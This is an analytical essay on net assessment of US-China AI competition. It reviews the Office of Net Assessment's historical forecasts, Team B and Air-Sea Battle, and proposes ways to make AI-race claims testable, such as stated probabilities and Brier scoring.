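Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. After it closed in 2021, some of its leaders continued the work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation that publishes comparisons of American and Chinese technology. *Mind the Gap* (2024), published by both Lawfare and CNAS, proposed an Office of Technology Net Assessment. It argued that ONA concentrated on military effects and that Washington had been slow to analyse long-term trends in semiconductors, 5G networks and biotechnology.

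Three proposals from 2026 are narrower. Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a change to the annual defence bill, would create a Pentagon cell to track AI in China and other adversaries. Moylan's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offers a House version of the Husted-Warner report on China. The table gives each proposal's status as filed, and none takes effect unless it becomes law.

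| Body or proposal | Legal status | Whom it studies |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Created by statute, closed in 2021 | Both sides |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Private, with no official authority | Both sides |
| Office of Technology Net Assessment | Proposal only | Both sides |
| Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee | Required by the defence act for fiscal 2026 | The Pentagon's own use of AI, and adversaries |
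| Harrigan's analytical cell | House amendment, offered June 2026 | Adversaries only |
| China AI Power Report | Senate bill and House amendment, 2026 | Mainly China |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce Department body with no statute of its own as of early 2026 | Both sides, mostly their models |

Harrigan's cell would write at least one classified assessment a year and keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes. It would also recommend countermeasures and changes to export controls. The same analysts would describe the threat and propose the response, but they would not measure the American side. Other parts of the amendment partly fill this gap. Pentagon staff would write badly needed definitions for different levels of AGI and run war games to find out how advanced AI could endanger existing American plans.

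Husted and Warner ask for a lot of detail on China, from the yield of chip factories to the price of humanoid robots. Officials would have to compare the Chinese figures with American and allied ones where applicable. An assessor would then have numbers for both sides, but would still have to work out why American companies and agencies behave as they do. The bill's best feature may be that officials would have to publish each year's estimate of Chinese AI chip production and a projection for the next. Readers could then check the forecasts, which ONA's secrecy rarely allowed.

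CAISI comes closest to doing net assessment. In June 2025, the commerce secretary told it to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and it has compared leading models from the two countries. Yet the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* counts only 20 to 30 full-time staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024, with no regular appropriation. The institute, which supports President Trump's agenda, wants Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year and have it report quarterly to national security leaders.

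The institute also wants CAISI to act as a "front door" through which American companies can ask for government help in winning the AI race. That role would fit badly with assessment, because an office meant to help American developers win will find it awkward to report that one of them is the problem.

Like the Competitive Strategies office, CAISI depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. A statute would protect it only partly. ONA's director reported to the secretary by law, and Hegseth still ordered the office closed in 2025.

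Companies own much of the evidence that any of these bodies would need about the American side, including the results of unreleased models, data on the chips used for research, and records of failures that never became public. Marshall's staff mostly didn't face this problem. The secretary of defense can order the Navy to open its files but has far less power over OpenAI. The Husted-Warner bill would let officials consult private industry, and Harrigan's proposal would send Pentagon staff to work at AI companies for at least 90 days at a time. Neither would require a developer to hand over its data.

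The America First Policy Institute suggests that the companies report to CAISI voluntarily and confidentially. These reports would be better than nothing, but the companies would choose what to include, and they have policies to promote, including on chip exports. An assessor could ask every leading developer the same questions and record which companies declined to answer.

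## Scoring the office's long-range judgments

Much of the long-range work that Marshall's office wrote, funded or helped with has now passed its target date, so we can check it against events. The results should affect how much we trust a twenty-year assessment of AI.

It seems fair to score the office's long-range judgments as long as the score covers what its people wrote at the time. Marshall might have objected, because he thought predictions were a dangerous foundation for national security, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019). But a diagnosis includes a view of where a competition is heading, and a secretary of defense who buys ships because of it is relying on a prediction.

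### A scoring procedure

1. Find the dated text. Someone's later memory of a briefing is not enough.
2. State the claim and its horizon, and note whether it is a forecast of what will probably happen or a scenario of what could.
3. Compare it with what others said then, and with the simplest forecast available, which is that recent trends will continue.
4. Check the outcome, using the same measure as the text.
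5. Judge influence separately, since leaders can ignore a correct assessment or act on a wrong one.

People usually skip the third step, which is to check whether the office's contemporaries made the same forecasts. It matters because an office deserves little credit for a correct forecast that most of them also made. The check needn't take much work, because surveys of old forecasts exist. Tangredi (2000), in *All Possible Wars?*, compared 36 studies of the security environment up to 2025. He found sixteen points on which most agreed and nine on which there was no clear majority, then checked these against more than 300 other sources.

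The table gives the results for five judgments.

| Judgment | Type | Accuracy | Compared with others then | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy in 2010 (1988) | Forecast | Good on the United States, poor on the other three | Simple trends did better on China and the Soviet Union | Fed into a public report, later effect unclear |
| Military revolution within one or two decades (1992) | Forecast | Right about the weapons, partly right about organisations | Soviet officers said it first | Large |
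| Asia in 2010–2015 (1996) | Scenarios | Right about Chinese missiles, wrong about Korean unification and a US-Japan split | Others also expected the missile threat | Hard to trace |
| China as a persistent competitor to 2025 (1999) | Forecast | Right, but loosely worded | Gloomier than some official views | Small at first |
| Abrupt climate change from 2010 (2003) | Scenario | Did not happen, and its authors thought it unlikely | Unusual in defence planning | Much press coverage, no clear effect on policy |

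### The world economy in 2010

The Reagan administration asked the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, a group of senior officials and scholars, to look twenty years ahead. Marshall and the RAND economist Charles Wolf were among the chairmen of its working groups, and Marshall helped lead the one on the future security environment. Wolf's team at RAND made economic projections for that group, which the Commission used in January 1988. *Long-Term Economic and Military Trends, 1950-2010* (Wolf, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 1989) gives the details. Because RAND made the projections, Marshall's office can take only part of the credit or blame for them.

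The team estimated growth in labour, capital and productivity for each of fifteen countries, and calculated gross national product from these estimates. They converted the results to dollars at purchasing-power parity, an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. The actual figures below are rounded World Bank estimates of gross domestic product on the same kind of scale, which is close enough to gross national product for this comparison.

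| Country | Projected for 2010, in billions of 1986 dollars | Share of US | Actual 2010, in trillions of 2010 dollars | Share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,859 | 100% | 15 | 100% |
| China | 3,791 | 48% | 12 | 80% |
| Japan | 3,714 | 47% | 4.5 | 30% |
| Soviet Union (actual: Russia) | 2,873 | 37% | 3 | 20% |

The team accurately projected American growth from 1990 to 2010, expecting 2.6 percent a year when the actual rate was about 2.5 percent. They underestimated China, which grew by about 10 percent a year instead of 4.7, and overestimated Japan, which grew by about 1 percent instead of 2.8.

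The Chinese figure would have been even further off without a second error. The team put China's economy in 1990 at about a third the size of America's, while the World Bank now estimates it was about a fifth. Starting too high partly made up for the team having underestimated its growth.

One apparent success is a coincidence. The projection put China's economy about 2 percent ahead of Japan's in 2010, the year China passed Japan to become the world's second-largest economy at market exchange rates. But on the measure Wolf and colleagues used, China had passed Japan about ten years earlier and was well over twice its size by 2010. The projection therefore got the ranking right but the growth rates wrong.

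A simple test is to extend each country's growth in the 1980s, using the team's own figures, for another twenty years:

| Share of US economy in 2010 | RAND projection | 1980s growth continued | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 48% | 72% | 80% |
| Japan | 47% | 57% | 30% |
| Soviet Union (actual: Russia) | 37% | 32% | 20% |

The simple trend was more accurate than the model for China and the Soviet Union, but less accurate for Japan. The team knew that its projected growth rate for China was well below both China's recent record and the 6 to 7 percent that the Chinese expected for the rest of the century. The official Chinese forecast was closer, although it was reasonable to expect a poor country's rapid growth to slow.

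The team made a different kind of mistake about the Soviet Union by assuming in every projection that it would still exist in 2010. Because Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms made the future uncertain, the team added three alternatives to its main projection, giving a range of $2.1 trillion to $4.7 trillion for the Soviet economy. In the lowest, the reforms failed and the economy was 27 percent the size of the American one. That was nearly correct, since the fifteen countries that replaced the Soviet Union had a combined economy roughly a quarter the size of the American one in 2010. The main projection put Soviet military spending that year at $411 billion, against $462 billion for the United States, but Russia actually spent less than a fifth of the American amount.

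The forecasts in the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy's *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988) were worded more carefully than the numerical projections. The report warned that economic failure might lead parts of the Soviet empire to "loosen their bonds", and that China might well become a military superpower, though one still behind the Soviet Union. All the commission's members endorsed these conclusions, including Henry Kissinger, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington. This weakens the claim that Marshall's circle foresaw China's rise when hardly anyone else did, since some of the country's best-known strategists had publicly endorsed a similar view.

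### The military revolution

Krepinevich's 1992 assessment was right about the weapons and their eventual spread to rivals, but the new organisations his definition of a revolution required mostly didn't emerge. In his foreword to a 1999 RAND book on information warfare, Marshall conceded that analysts still lacked both a framework and adequate models for judging its effects.

The office didn't originate the idea either. The 1988 Commission had already reported that the Soviet military expected "revolutionary changes in the nature of war". The office took Soviet theory seriously and persuaded Americans to think about it, which was valuable but counts more as influence than as foresight.

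### Early work on China

In 1996 a summer study for the Pentagon drew up about ten scenarios for Asia in 2010 to 2015, grouped into four families. Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist, summarised them the next year at a meeting that Marshall hosted, and St. Martin and Eustace (1997) recorded them in *China Seminar*.

In one family of scenarios, China built a large force of accurate missiles that made American bases and carriers vulnerable, which could create a "keep out zone" in the Pacific. This described well what China went on to do, although no war has tested how well the zone would work. In the same family, China also used its missiles to force Taiwan into reunification, which has not happened.

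The other families of scenarios did worse. Korea did not unify, and the American alliance with Japan did not break up. Nuclear weapons spread to North Korea and openly to Pakistan, but not to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Indonesia. Friedberg told the meeting that the scenarios covered what could happen, not what necessarily would, so these misses don't count as failed forecasts and the missile scenario can't count as a full success.

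The participants thought about the long range but were still surprised by near-term events. Several said nobody had anticipated China's missile launches near Taiwan in March 1996, because people assumed China cared only about money. Michael Pillsbury, who studied Chinese military writing for the office, doubted that a Chinese revolution in military affairs would happen in the near term.

The Department of Defense's *Asia 2025* (1999) came out of another summer study, in Newport, Rhode Island. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Weekly Flash Update 21 March 2000* (2000) quoted its main forecast, that "China will be a persistent competitor of the United States". That was correct. But the study also said that a stable, powerful China would constantly challenge the status quo, and that a weak, unstable one could be dangerous too. Because it found a threat in both cases, it deserves credit for forecasting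 rivalry but not for forecasting China's strength.

The study did better than some views of the time. The same Nautilus bulletin reported a speech in which the American commander in the Pacific hoped that Asian countries could build a lasting security structure together. In 2001, The Christian Science Monitor's *US military tries to plan for rise of Asia* quoted a CIA-sponsored study that called estimates of China's next fifteen years "fraught with unknowables" and doubted that China could easily carry out its economic reforms. That was an honest statement of uncertainty, but the more confident study turned out to be more accurate.

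But others had noticed the military problem. A columnist for World Politics Review recalls a 1998 briefing in Hawaii at which a scholar showed slides of Chinese missiles closing in on American aircraft carriers. This is weak evidence under the procedure's first rule because it is a memory rather than a dated text.

*Asia 2025* recommended a maritime strategy. In 2001 Marshall ran a secret review for the new Bush administration. According to StrategyPage's *China* (2001), the review assumed that Chinese missiles could wreck most forward American bases before the United States was ready to fight. It called for more submarines and bombers and fewer Army divisions. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States instead spent most of the next decade on land wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The judgment that the bases were vulnerable now looks good, especially after Iran's attacks in 2026, but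 for years it had little effect on what the Pentagon did.

### The climate scenario of 2003

In October 2003 the consultants Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall wrote *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications for United States National Security* for Marshall's office. They imagined that global warming would disrupt the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, and modeled this on a sudden cooling about 8,200 years ago. In the scenario, the currents collapse in 2010. Northern Europe cools by up to 6 degrees Fahrenheit, and countries fight over food, water and energy.

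Schwartz and Randall wrote that the scenario was plausible but not the most likely outcome. As a forecast, it would have clearly failed, because the currents weakened by about 30 percent in 2009 and 2010 but then recovered, and Europe has become warmer. In February 2004, the Observer called the report secret and made the scenario sound like a Pentagon prediction.

A scenario needs other tests, such as whether the mechanism could work and whether planners learned from it. Climate scientists take a collapse of these currents seriously, though few would have expected one so soon. The scenario also raised a danger that defence planners rarely considered in 2003, and it recommended rehearsing responses to food and water shortages. The exercise was useful overall, but it is hard to point to a Pentagon decision that it changed.

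We can't tell how unlikely the collapse was from the fact that it didn't happen. If one analyst had given it a 1 percent chance and another 10 percent, the lack of a collapse would favour the first by a ratio of only 99 to 90. We would need dozens of similar scenarios, each with a stated probability, to learn which analyst was better.

### Admirers and sceptics

The fullest case for Marshall is *The Last Warrior*, a 2015 biography by Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts. They credit him with seeing early that the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces were weaker than they looked, expecting an easy victory over Iraq in 1991, doubting the plans for Iraq in 2003, and urging a shift towards Asia. Foreign Affairs' *Measures of Power* (2019) places him among the "most consistent and perceptive contributors" to American defence strategy. RSIS adds that his office supported Air-Sea Battle, a concept for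 fighting a well-armed opponent mainly with air and naval forces. Thomas Mahnken, who also worked in the office, has argued that its approach to the Soviet Union should be revived against China.

Michael Desch, a political scientist at Notre Dame, made the opposing case in The National Interest. He thinks the CIA's work on the Soviet economy was better than the biographers allow, and that Marshall wrongly believed the Soviets used their resources more efficiently than the Americans did. He also points out that many other strategists recognised China's rise, and thinks Marshall overlooked terrorism before 2001 because he concentrated on China and new weapons. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist, is another prominent sceptic.

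Desch seems right about China. He is less convincing on the Soviet economy, because Marshall's 1975 estimate of its military burden proved fairly accurate. That estimate rested partly on evidence that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA assumed. The point about terrorism is fair, but the office's job was to compare major military competitors, and other agencies were supposed to watch terrorists. Missing the attacks was a consequence of choosing that subject, and is little evidence of how well the office studied it.

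Desch's best question is why Marshall planned for an endless competition if he knew that the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. One answer is that a country can be economically weak and militarily dangerous for decades. But in that case, Marshall's diagnosis should have included a view on how long the Soviets could sustain the competition, and no published text shows him giving one. Later interviews with Soviet officials, which suggested that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, make this omission more serious.

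### Why there is no clean verdict

By Desch's count in 2014, the office had produced about twenty-five net assessments, and the government had declassified only the one from 1992. One assessment is too small a sample to judge the office by, and officials may be more willing to release work that has proved accurate. Most of the evidence above therefore comes from summer studies, seminars and contractors' reports instead of the office's main product.

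People also remember hits better than misses. The eleventh summer study, led by Marshall and James Roche, examined energy (Department of Defense 1997), and admirers rarely mention it. If a study contains ten independent scenarios, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. An office that produced such studies could therefore look farsighted after most of them without any special insight.

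Vague dates also make judgments hard to score. A forecast of "persistent" competition has no deadline, and neither does a claim that a revolution is still under way. Krepinevich's "one or two decades" is much better because a reader can check it in 2002 and again in 2012.

Most of the history comes from people close to Marshall. CSBA, where Krepinevich and Watts went after leaving Marshall's office, reportedly received almost $3 million a year from that office, about 40 percent of CSBA's budget. Schutte's *Casting Net Assessment* (2015) describes a small, "intensely loyal" circle that guards Marshall's reputation. Schutte, an Air Force officer, had access to Marshall and says he was free to reach his own conclusions, but he also thanks Watts for research material. The insiders may still be right, since they know things that outsiders don't, and Krepinevich and Watts do criticise Marshall.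 Strategic Study India's *The Last Warrior* (2015), a review of their biography of him, quotes them as saying that he "did not go out of his way to allay mistrust" and lost influence as a result.

Marshall's influence is as hard to measure as his accuracy. Armed Forces Journal's *Yoda in the Pentagon* repeats the story that he encouraged spending on bombers to draw the Soviets into costly air defenses, but notes that he would not confirm it. Desch searched the memoirs of the defense secretaries Marshall served and found only two mentions of him, one perfunctory and one enthusiastic. The secretaries may have had good reason to leave out a secret adviser, so the scarcity of mentions doesn't prove that he had little influence.

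Finally, a warning can change the outcome it predicts. General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, said of Marshall's work on the military revolution, "We translated every word he wrote" (quoted by Schutte). If Chinese officers built their missile force partly because of what they read, the office helped bring about the threat it described. Conversely, if the Pentagon had heeded the warning about its Pacific bases and dispersed them in 2001, that warning might now look exaggerated.

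### What the record implies for AI

Marshall ran the office for 41 years, which is long enough to make and check only two twenty-year judgments in succession. Nobody can build much of a track record from two results. A claim made in December 2026 about the AI balance in 2046 will therefore rest mainly on its reasoning, and the assessor's reputation should count for little.

The office and its collaborators were fairly good at identifying subjects that would matter, including China, precision weapons and vulnerable bases. They were much worse at estimating magnitudes and predicting sudden changes. The 1988 projections missed China's share by a wide margin, even though national output is one of the steadier things to forecast. AI inputs grow much faster, so small disagreements about growth rates produce large differences sooner. If two analysts start from the same level of compute in a country,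 but one expects it to grow 2 times a year and the other 2.5 times, their forecasts will differ by a factor of 3 after five years and about 87 after twenty.

Twenty-year judgments about which resources and institutions will matter in AI therefore deserve some weight, but those about how far ahead either country will be deserve almost none. Judgments about a lead in electricity supply may be an exception, because supply changes slowly.

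Wolf's team varied the growth rate, the starting point and the military burden in its Soviet projections, but always assumed that the Soviet Union would survive. An AI assessment might similarly vary chip supplies and export rules while assuming that OpenAI, DeepSeek and the present division between companies and governments will all still exist in 2046. As a further check, it should include at least one alternative that drops each assumption.

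An assessor can also use nearer-term forecasts to test a long-range claim. Anyone who expects China to become self-sufficient in AI chips by the 2040s should forecast what share of leading Chinese models will train on Chinese chips by 2030, and with what probability. An assessor can check the claim that automated research will decide the competition against the forecasts of full automation for 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. Passing these tests wouldn't prove a twenty-year claim, but failing several would be a good reason to abandon it long before 2046.

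## Guarding against threat inflation and untestable claims

A near-term forecast is a useful test only if the forecaster faces consequences when it is wrong. Critics of net assessment doubt that assessors face any, and they think the method itself encourages threat inflation.

An assessor begins by naming a rival, and may then interpret whatever the rival does as a move in the contest. The assessor may see a new port as a future naval base, and a cancelled weapon as a way to free money for a more dangerous one. Assessments look twenty years ahead, so most readers will have retired before they can check the predictions. Secrecy keeps the work from the people most likely to spot a mistake. The services, contractors and institutes that use or produce the work also tend to get more money when the threat grows. An assessor therefore risks very little by exaggerating a danger, but may be blamed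 for a defeat after underestimating one.

Two episodes linked to Marshall's office, one from the Cold War and one concerning China, help show how much of this is true.

### Team B

By 1969 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Several members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates understated Soviet strength, and they wanted outsiders to examine the same secret data. George Bush, the director of central intelligence, agreed in 1976. Two outside panels studied technical questions. A third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to this panel.

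Team B's CIA report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledged that the team's members were chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The team had twelve weeks for its work and concluded that official analysts had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In Team B's view, those leaders believed that a country could fight and win a nuclear war and wanted the forces to do it.

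Marshall briefed Team B but was not a member. The team said it was not doing a net assessment, since it hardly looked at American forces. It also relied heavily on published Soviet doctrine, a habit Marshall had criticised ten years earlier. The episode is therefore better evidence about hand-picked panels than about his method. But Team B's main argument was a warning against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival resembles one's own side. Net assessors often give the same warning, and an analyst who follows it can easily start assuming that the rival is worse.

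To its credit, Team B made some testable claims. The outcomes below come from the CIA's later history of its work on the Soviet Union.

| Team B's claim in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviets would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
| They could quickly convert SS-20 medium-range missiles into intercontinental ones | They converted none |
| Civilian needs would not limit Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Moscow had just cut back its rate of military spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

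The CIA's history concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. The CIA isn't a neutral judge, since it was the team's target, but the bomber count is hard to dispute. Former Soviet officials later gave a more mixed account, confirming that Moscow had wanted nuclear superiority but suggesting that Americans had overestimated its aggressiveness.

Another of Team B's claims was much harder to test. The Soviets had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without using sound, yet American intelligence had seen no working system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

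A failed search can't make a hidden weapon more likely to exist unless there is separate evidence of concealment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts start with a 30 percent chance that the weapon exists, and that they would detect it 60 percent of the time if it did. If they look and find nothing, the chance should fall to about 15 percent (0.12 ÷ 0.82). If they would detect it only 10 percent of the time, the chance should fall to about 28 percent. Team B had a fair point that American analysts understood the technology poorly and should not have been so sure the Soviets would fail, but that was a reason to remain uncertain rather than to become more worried.

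Secrecy made the argument worse, because the conclusions leaked to the press in late 1976 without the evidence. Pipes (1986) writes in *Team B* that Cyrus Vance, the incoming secretary of state, admitted at his confirmation hearings that he had not read the report. It was still classified ten years later, and Pipes suspected that the CIA was keeping it secret to avoid embarrassment. He also thought that official estimates had improved in every respect after 1976. According to the CIA's history, Team B had little direct effect and the changes came from new evidence.

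In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside review but found that the choice of members had predetermined this panel's conclusions. The two technical panels did better, with real give-and-take between outsiders and officials. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended Team B, arguing that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased, and that the objective standard is how well an argument predicts events. He thought Team B's predictions were holding up in 1978, but by 1984 many of them had proved wrong.

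Team B still has admirers. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a reprint from a Virginia institute that studies nuclear policy, introduces the report by warning that some of the errors it identified still harm American assessments. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a comment in the agency's own files, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. That seems a fair verdict on Team B's critique, but it doesn't vindicate Team B's forecasts.

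### Air-Sea Battle and the security dilemma

Marshall's office had closer ties to Air-Sea Battle, the Air Force and Navy's concept for fighting a country that tries to keep American forces out of its region. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the office began running war games on this problem in the early and mid-1990s. It also helped pay for Pacific Vision, an Air Force war game held in October 2008. Air Force staff began working on the concept after the game, according to Amitai Etzioni's *Avoiding War with China*.

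A detailed public version, CSBA's *AirSea Battle* (van Tol, Gunzinger and colleagues, 2010), described a war with China in two stages. American and allied forces would first survive a Chinese attack, blind China's sensors and networks, and suppress its long-range missiles. They would then sustain a longer campaign, with a distant blockade and more weapons production at home. Its four authors, two of whom had worked for Marshall, said the aim was to preserve a stable military balance, not to confront or contain China.

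The concept drew criticism in Washington as well as Beijing. Small Wars Journal's *Air-Sea Battle and the Office of Net Assessment* (2012) quotes a Washington Post report that it had angered the Chinese military and that some Army and Marine officers thought it far too expensive. Brookings' *Going Beyond “Air-Sea Battle” in Asia and the Pacific* reports that some people in the Pentagon suspected the Navy and Air Force of trying to take money from the Army, but it also describes the concept as reflecting some needed rethinking. Etzioni objected that elected civilians had not properly reviewed the military's preparations for war with China. He added in HuffPost that contractors were presumably encouraging the Pentagon, but he gave no evidence for this assumption.

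A more serious criticism concerned the *security dilemma*. When one country arms to feel safer, its rival may feel less safe and arm in response, leaving both worse off. In RAND's *Escalation Cause* (2013), David Gompert and Terrence Kelly applied this to Air-Sea Battle. Most of its targets were in China, and American forces would have to hit them before they could do much damage. Chinese commanders would know this, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to strike first. Gompert and Kelly also thought China might try even harder to build the weapons that worried the Pentagon.

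The dilemma makes threat forecasts very hard to score. If China builds more missiles after Americans prepare to destroy them, the forecaster can say that the warning was right, and the critic can say that the preparations caused the build-up. In HRANA's *Defining Air-Sea Battle*, van Tol replies that China was seeking such weapons "well before ASB". Marshall's office was indeed already studying these weapons in the 1990s, so the concept didn't start the build-up, but it could still have accelerated it. Nobody knows how much China would have built anyway, or how much the Soviet Union would have built up its air defences without American bombers.

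CSBA also went beyond its own evidence when it called China's build-up "unprovoked and unwarranted", which is a judgment about motives. Van Tol and colleagues had themselves argued that planners should judge a rival's military capabilities because its intentions can change overnight. Gompert and Kelly thought the Chinese regarded American forces in the western Pacific as a threat and mostly saw their own weapons as defensive. An assessor doesn't have to agree with Beijing, but should record its explanation and say what evidence would count against that explanation.

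The two sides disagreed less about the danger than about the response. RAND's commentators accepted that American forces in the region were increasingly vulnerable, but they wanted to spread those forces out and give allies their own weapons for keeping an attacker away. In June 2012, the National Defense University's Center for Strategic Research (2012) published another alternative, Offshore Control, meant to slow a crisis and reduce the pressure to escalate. The warning about vulnerable bases has held up well, so Air-Sea Battle is a weak example of threat inflation. It better illustrates how an accurate assessment of a threat can make people more willing to trust a risky plan.

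### Two replies to the objection

Defenders of net assessment can point out that it looks for a rival's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Marshall's 1975 critique of the CIA, for example, stressed the strain on the Soviet economy. An analyst who only wanted to frighten Congress would have had little reason to do that.

Team B drew a different conclusion from the same evidence of high military spending. It argued that defence had an almost absolute first claim on what it called a "large and expanding GNP". Marshall saw a higher Soviet burden as a sign that the Soviets might struggle to keep up, while Team B saw it as a sign that they would do anything to achieve their aims. The spending figure alone couldn't show which was right. Marshall's interpretation looks much better in hindsight, and he reached it by asking what the effort cost the Soviets.

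Understating a threat also does harm. In 1964 American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but they ended up with 1,371. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest estimates, had expected no more than 900. Analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. According to the CIA's history, these low forecasts helped cause the alarm of the 1970s, because officials who had been surprised once were quicker to believe the worst. An office that responds to the charge of threat inflation by lowering all its estimates may therefore help cause a later overreaction.

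### Who gains from an AI race

The people who warn most loudly about losing an AI race to China often have something to sell. Transformer has collected much of the evidence. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive also warned about China, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion.

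Other companies have used the race to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group whose 2025 advertisements warned of a race with China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. In 2017, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

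This is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the contracts or that the warnings were false. Transformer discloses ties of its own. Its main funder supported two research institutes that, according to the article, helped shape the Biden administration's approach to China, including the export controls. The article criticises that approach as well as the companies', which makes it more credible.

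There is also plenty of evidence that the competition is real. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Chinese models have since come within months of the American ones. David Edelman calls the race a simplification, but he said on a Brookings podcast in June 2026 that China has a political and economic imperative that "revolves around a race". He thought Americans used the idea more to justify policies they already wanted. An assessor can accept both that the rivalry exists and that many of the people describing it gain from making it sound more decisive than it is.

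The story can support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify withholding advanced chips from China, while Nvidia and Trump's adviser David Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible.

Officials have also used conflicting claims about who is ahead to support the same policy. In early 2025 Sacks said the success of DeepSeek's R1 model showed that the race was very close, and that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's AI rules. By June 2026 Trump was saying that the United States led China "by a lot", while his interior secretary warned that it must not lose the race. Ryan Hass, the podcast's host, noted that officials often used the race to explain their push for more energy and less regulation.

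Arguments for export controls have followed a similar pattern. In February 2025 Randall Schriver, vice chair of the U.S.-China Commission, told Axios that the news about DeepSeek was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter controls. Anthropic has since argued that the United States is ahead and should use tight controls to lock in its lead.

These positions can be consistent, since a country may want the same policy whether it is defending a lead or trying to recover one. But if a policy is right in both cases, the size of the gap is not a reason to adopt it. It would be useful to ask its supporters what gap, if any, would change their minds.

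Michael Kuiken, another member of the commission, told Axios that Americans should "assume" that China could surprise them with its progress at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to detect it. He wanted the government to begin an effort like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would reach AGI first. His assumption is a reasonable precaution, but no evidence could refute it. It is useless as evidence about China because it would be just as true if Chinese labs were ten years behind.

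Talk of a race can also create a security dilemma in AI. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the US government published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If China then drops those guardrails, some Americans will cite that as proof that it was racing all along.

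### Safeguards an assessor can use

"China is rapidly closing the AI gap" is too vague to be wrong. It gives no measure, date or probability. An assessor who doubted the claim could write this instead:

> We estimate an 80 percent probability that, on 31 December 2027, the best publicly available Chinese model will trail the best American one by at least four months on Epoch AI's index. We measure the lag from the date an American model first matched the Chinese model's score. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the index, we will use CAISI's most recent estimate.

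Someone who believed the original claim might put the probability at 40 percent. Both sides would then know exactly what they disagreed about and when they would learn the outcome.

The assessor should also write down in advance what would change the conclusion, because otherwise almost any result can later seem to fit it. For example, a Chinese lag of less than two months, while Chinese labs were using fewer rented foreign chips, would be strong evidence against the view that export controls protect the American lead. A lag of more than nine months would make it hard to keep warning that China was about to overtake the United States.

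Assessors should examine their own side as closely as the rival's. In the 1970s, Team B and others called the growth of Soviet nuclear forces "unprecedented". According to the CIA's history, the Soviets added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, while the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. An AI assessor who cites Chinese subsidies, military purchases or secrecy as signs of hostile intent should compare them with their American equivalents.

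Outside review is valuable if the reviewers start with different opinions. After Team B, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended broadly representative panels. It also wanted estimates to include their assumptions and any contradictions between new and old findings. Senator Malcolm Wallop preferred competing teams, each making the best case it could, because he thought committees produced hedged consensus. Either arrangement could work for AI. A panel might include a chip seller, a supporter of export controls, someone who reads Chinese policy documents in the original, and someone who doubts there is a race. Each should disclose who pays them, especially since the Pentagon struggled to track what its own contractors delivered.

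Some of this is possible even when the work is secret. Reviewers can have security clearances, and an office could publish its forecasts once their dates have passed, with sensitive sources removed.

### Scoring the forecasts

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts that number from the stated probability, squares the difference, and averages the results across all forecasts. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1.

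The table scores three forecasts using invented outcomes, in which only the first came true.

| Forecast for 2027 | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese lag is at least four months on 31 December | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in July or later | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| The Chinese lag is more than nine months on 31 December | 30% | False | 0.09 |

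The average score is 0.163. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, so this assessor did better than a person who claimed to know nothing. That is a low standard, and three forecasts are far too few to show skill. A tougher comparison would be with someone who expected the current lag and release schedule to continue.

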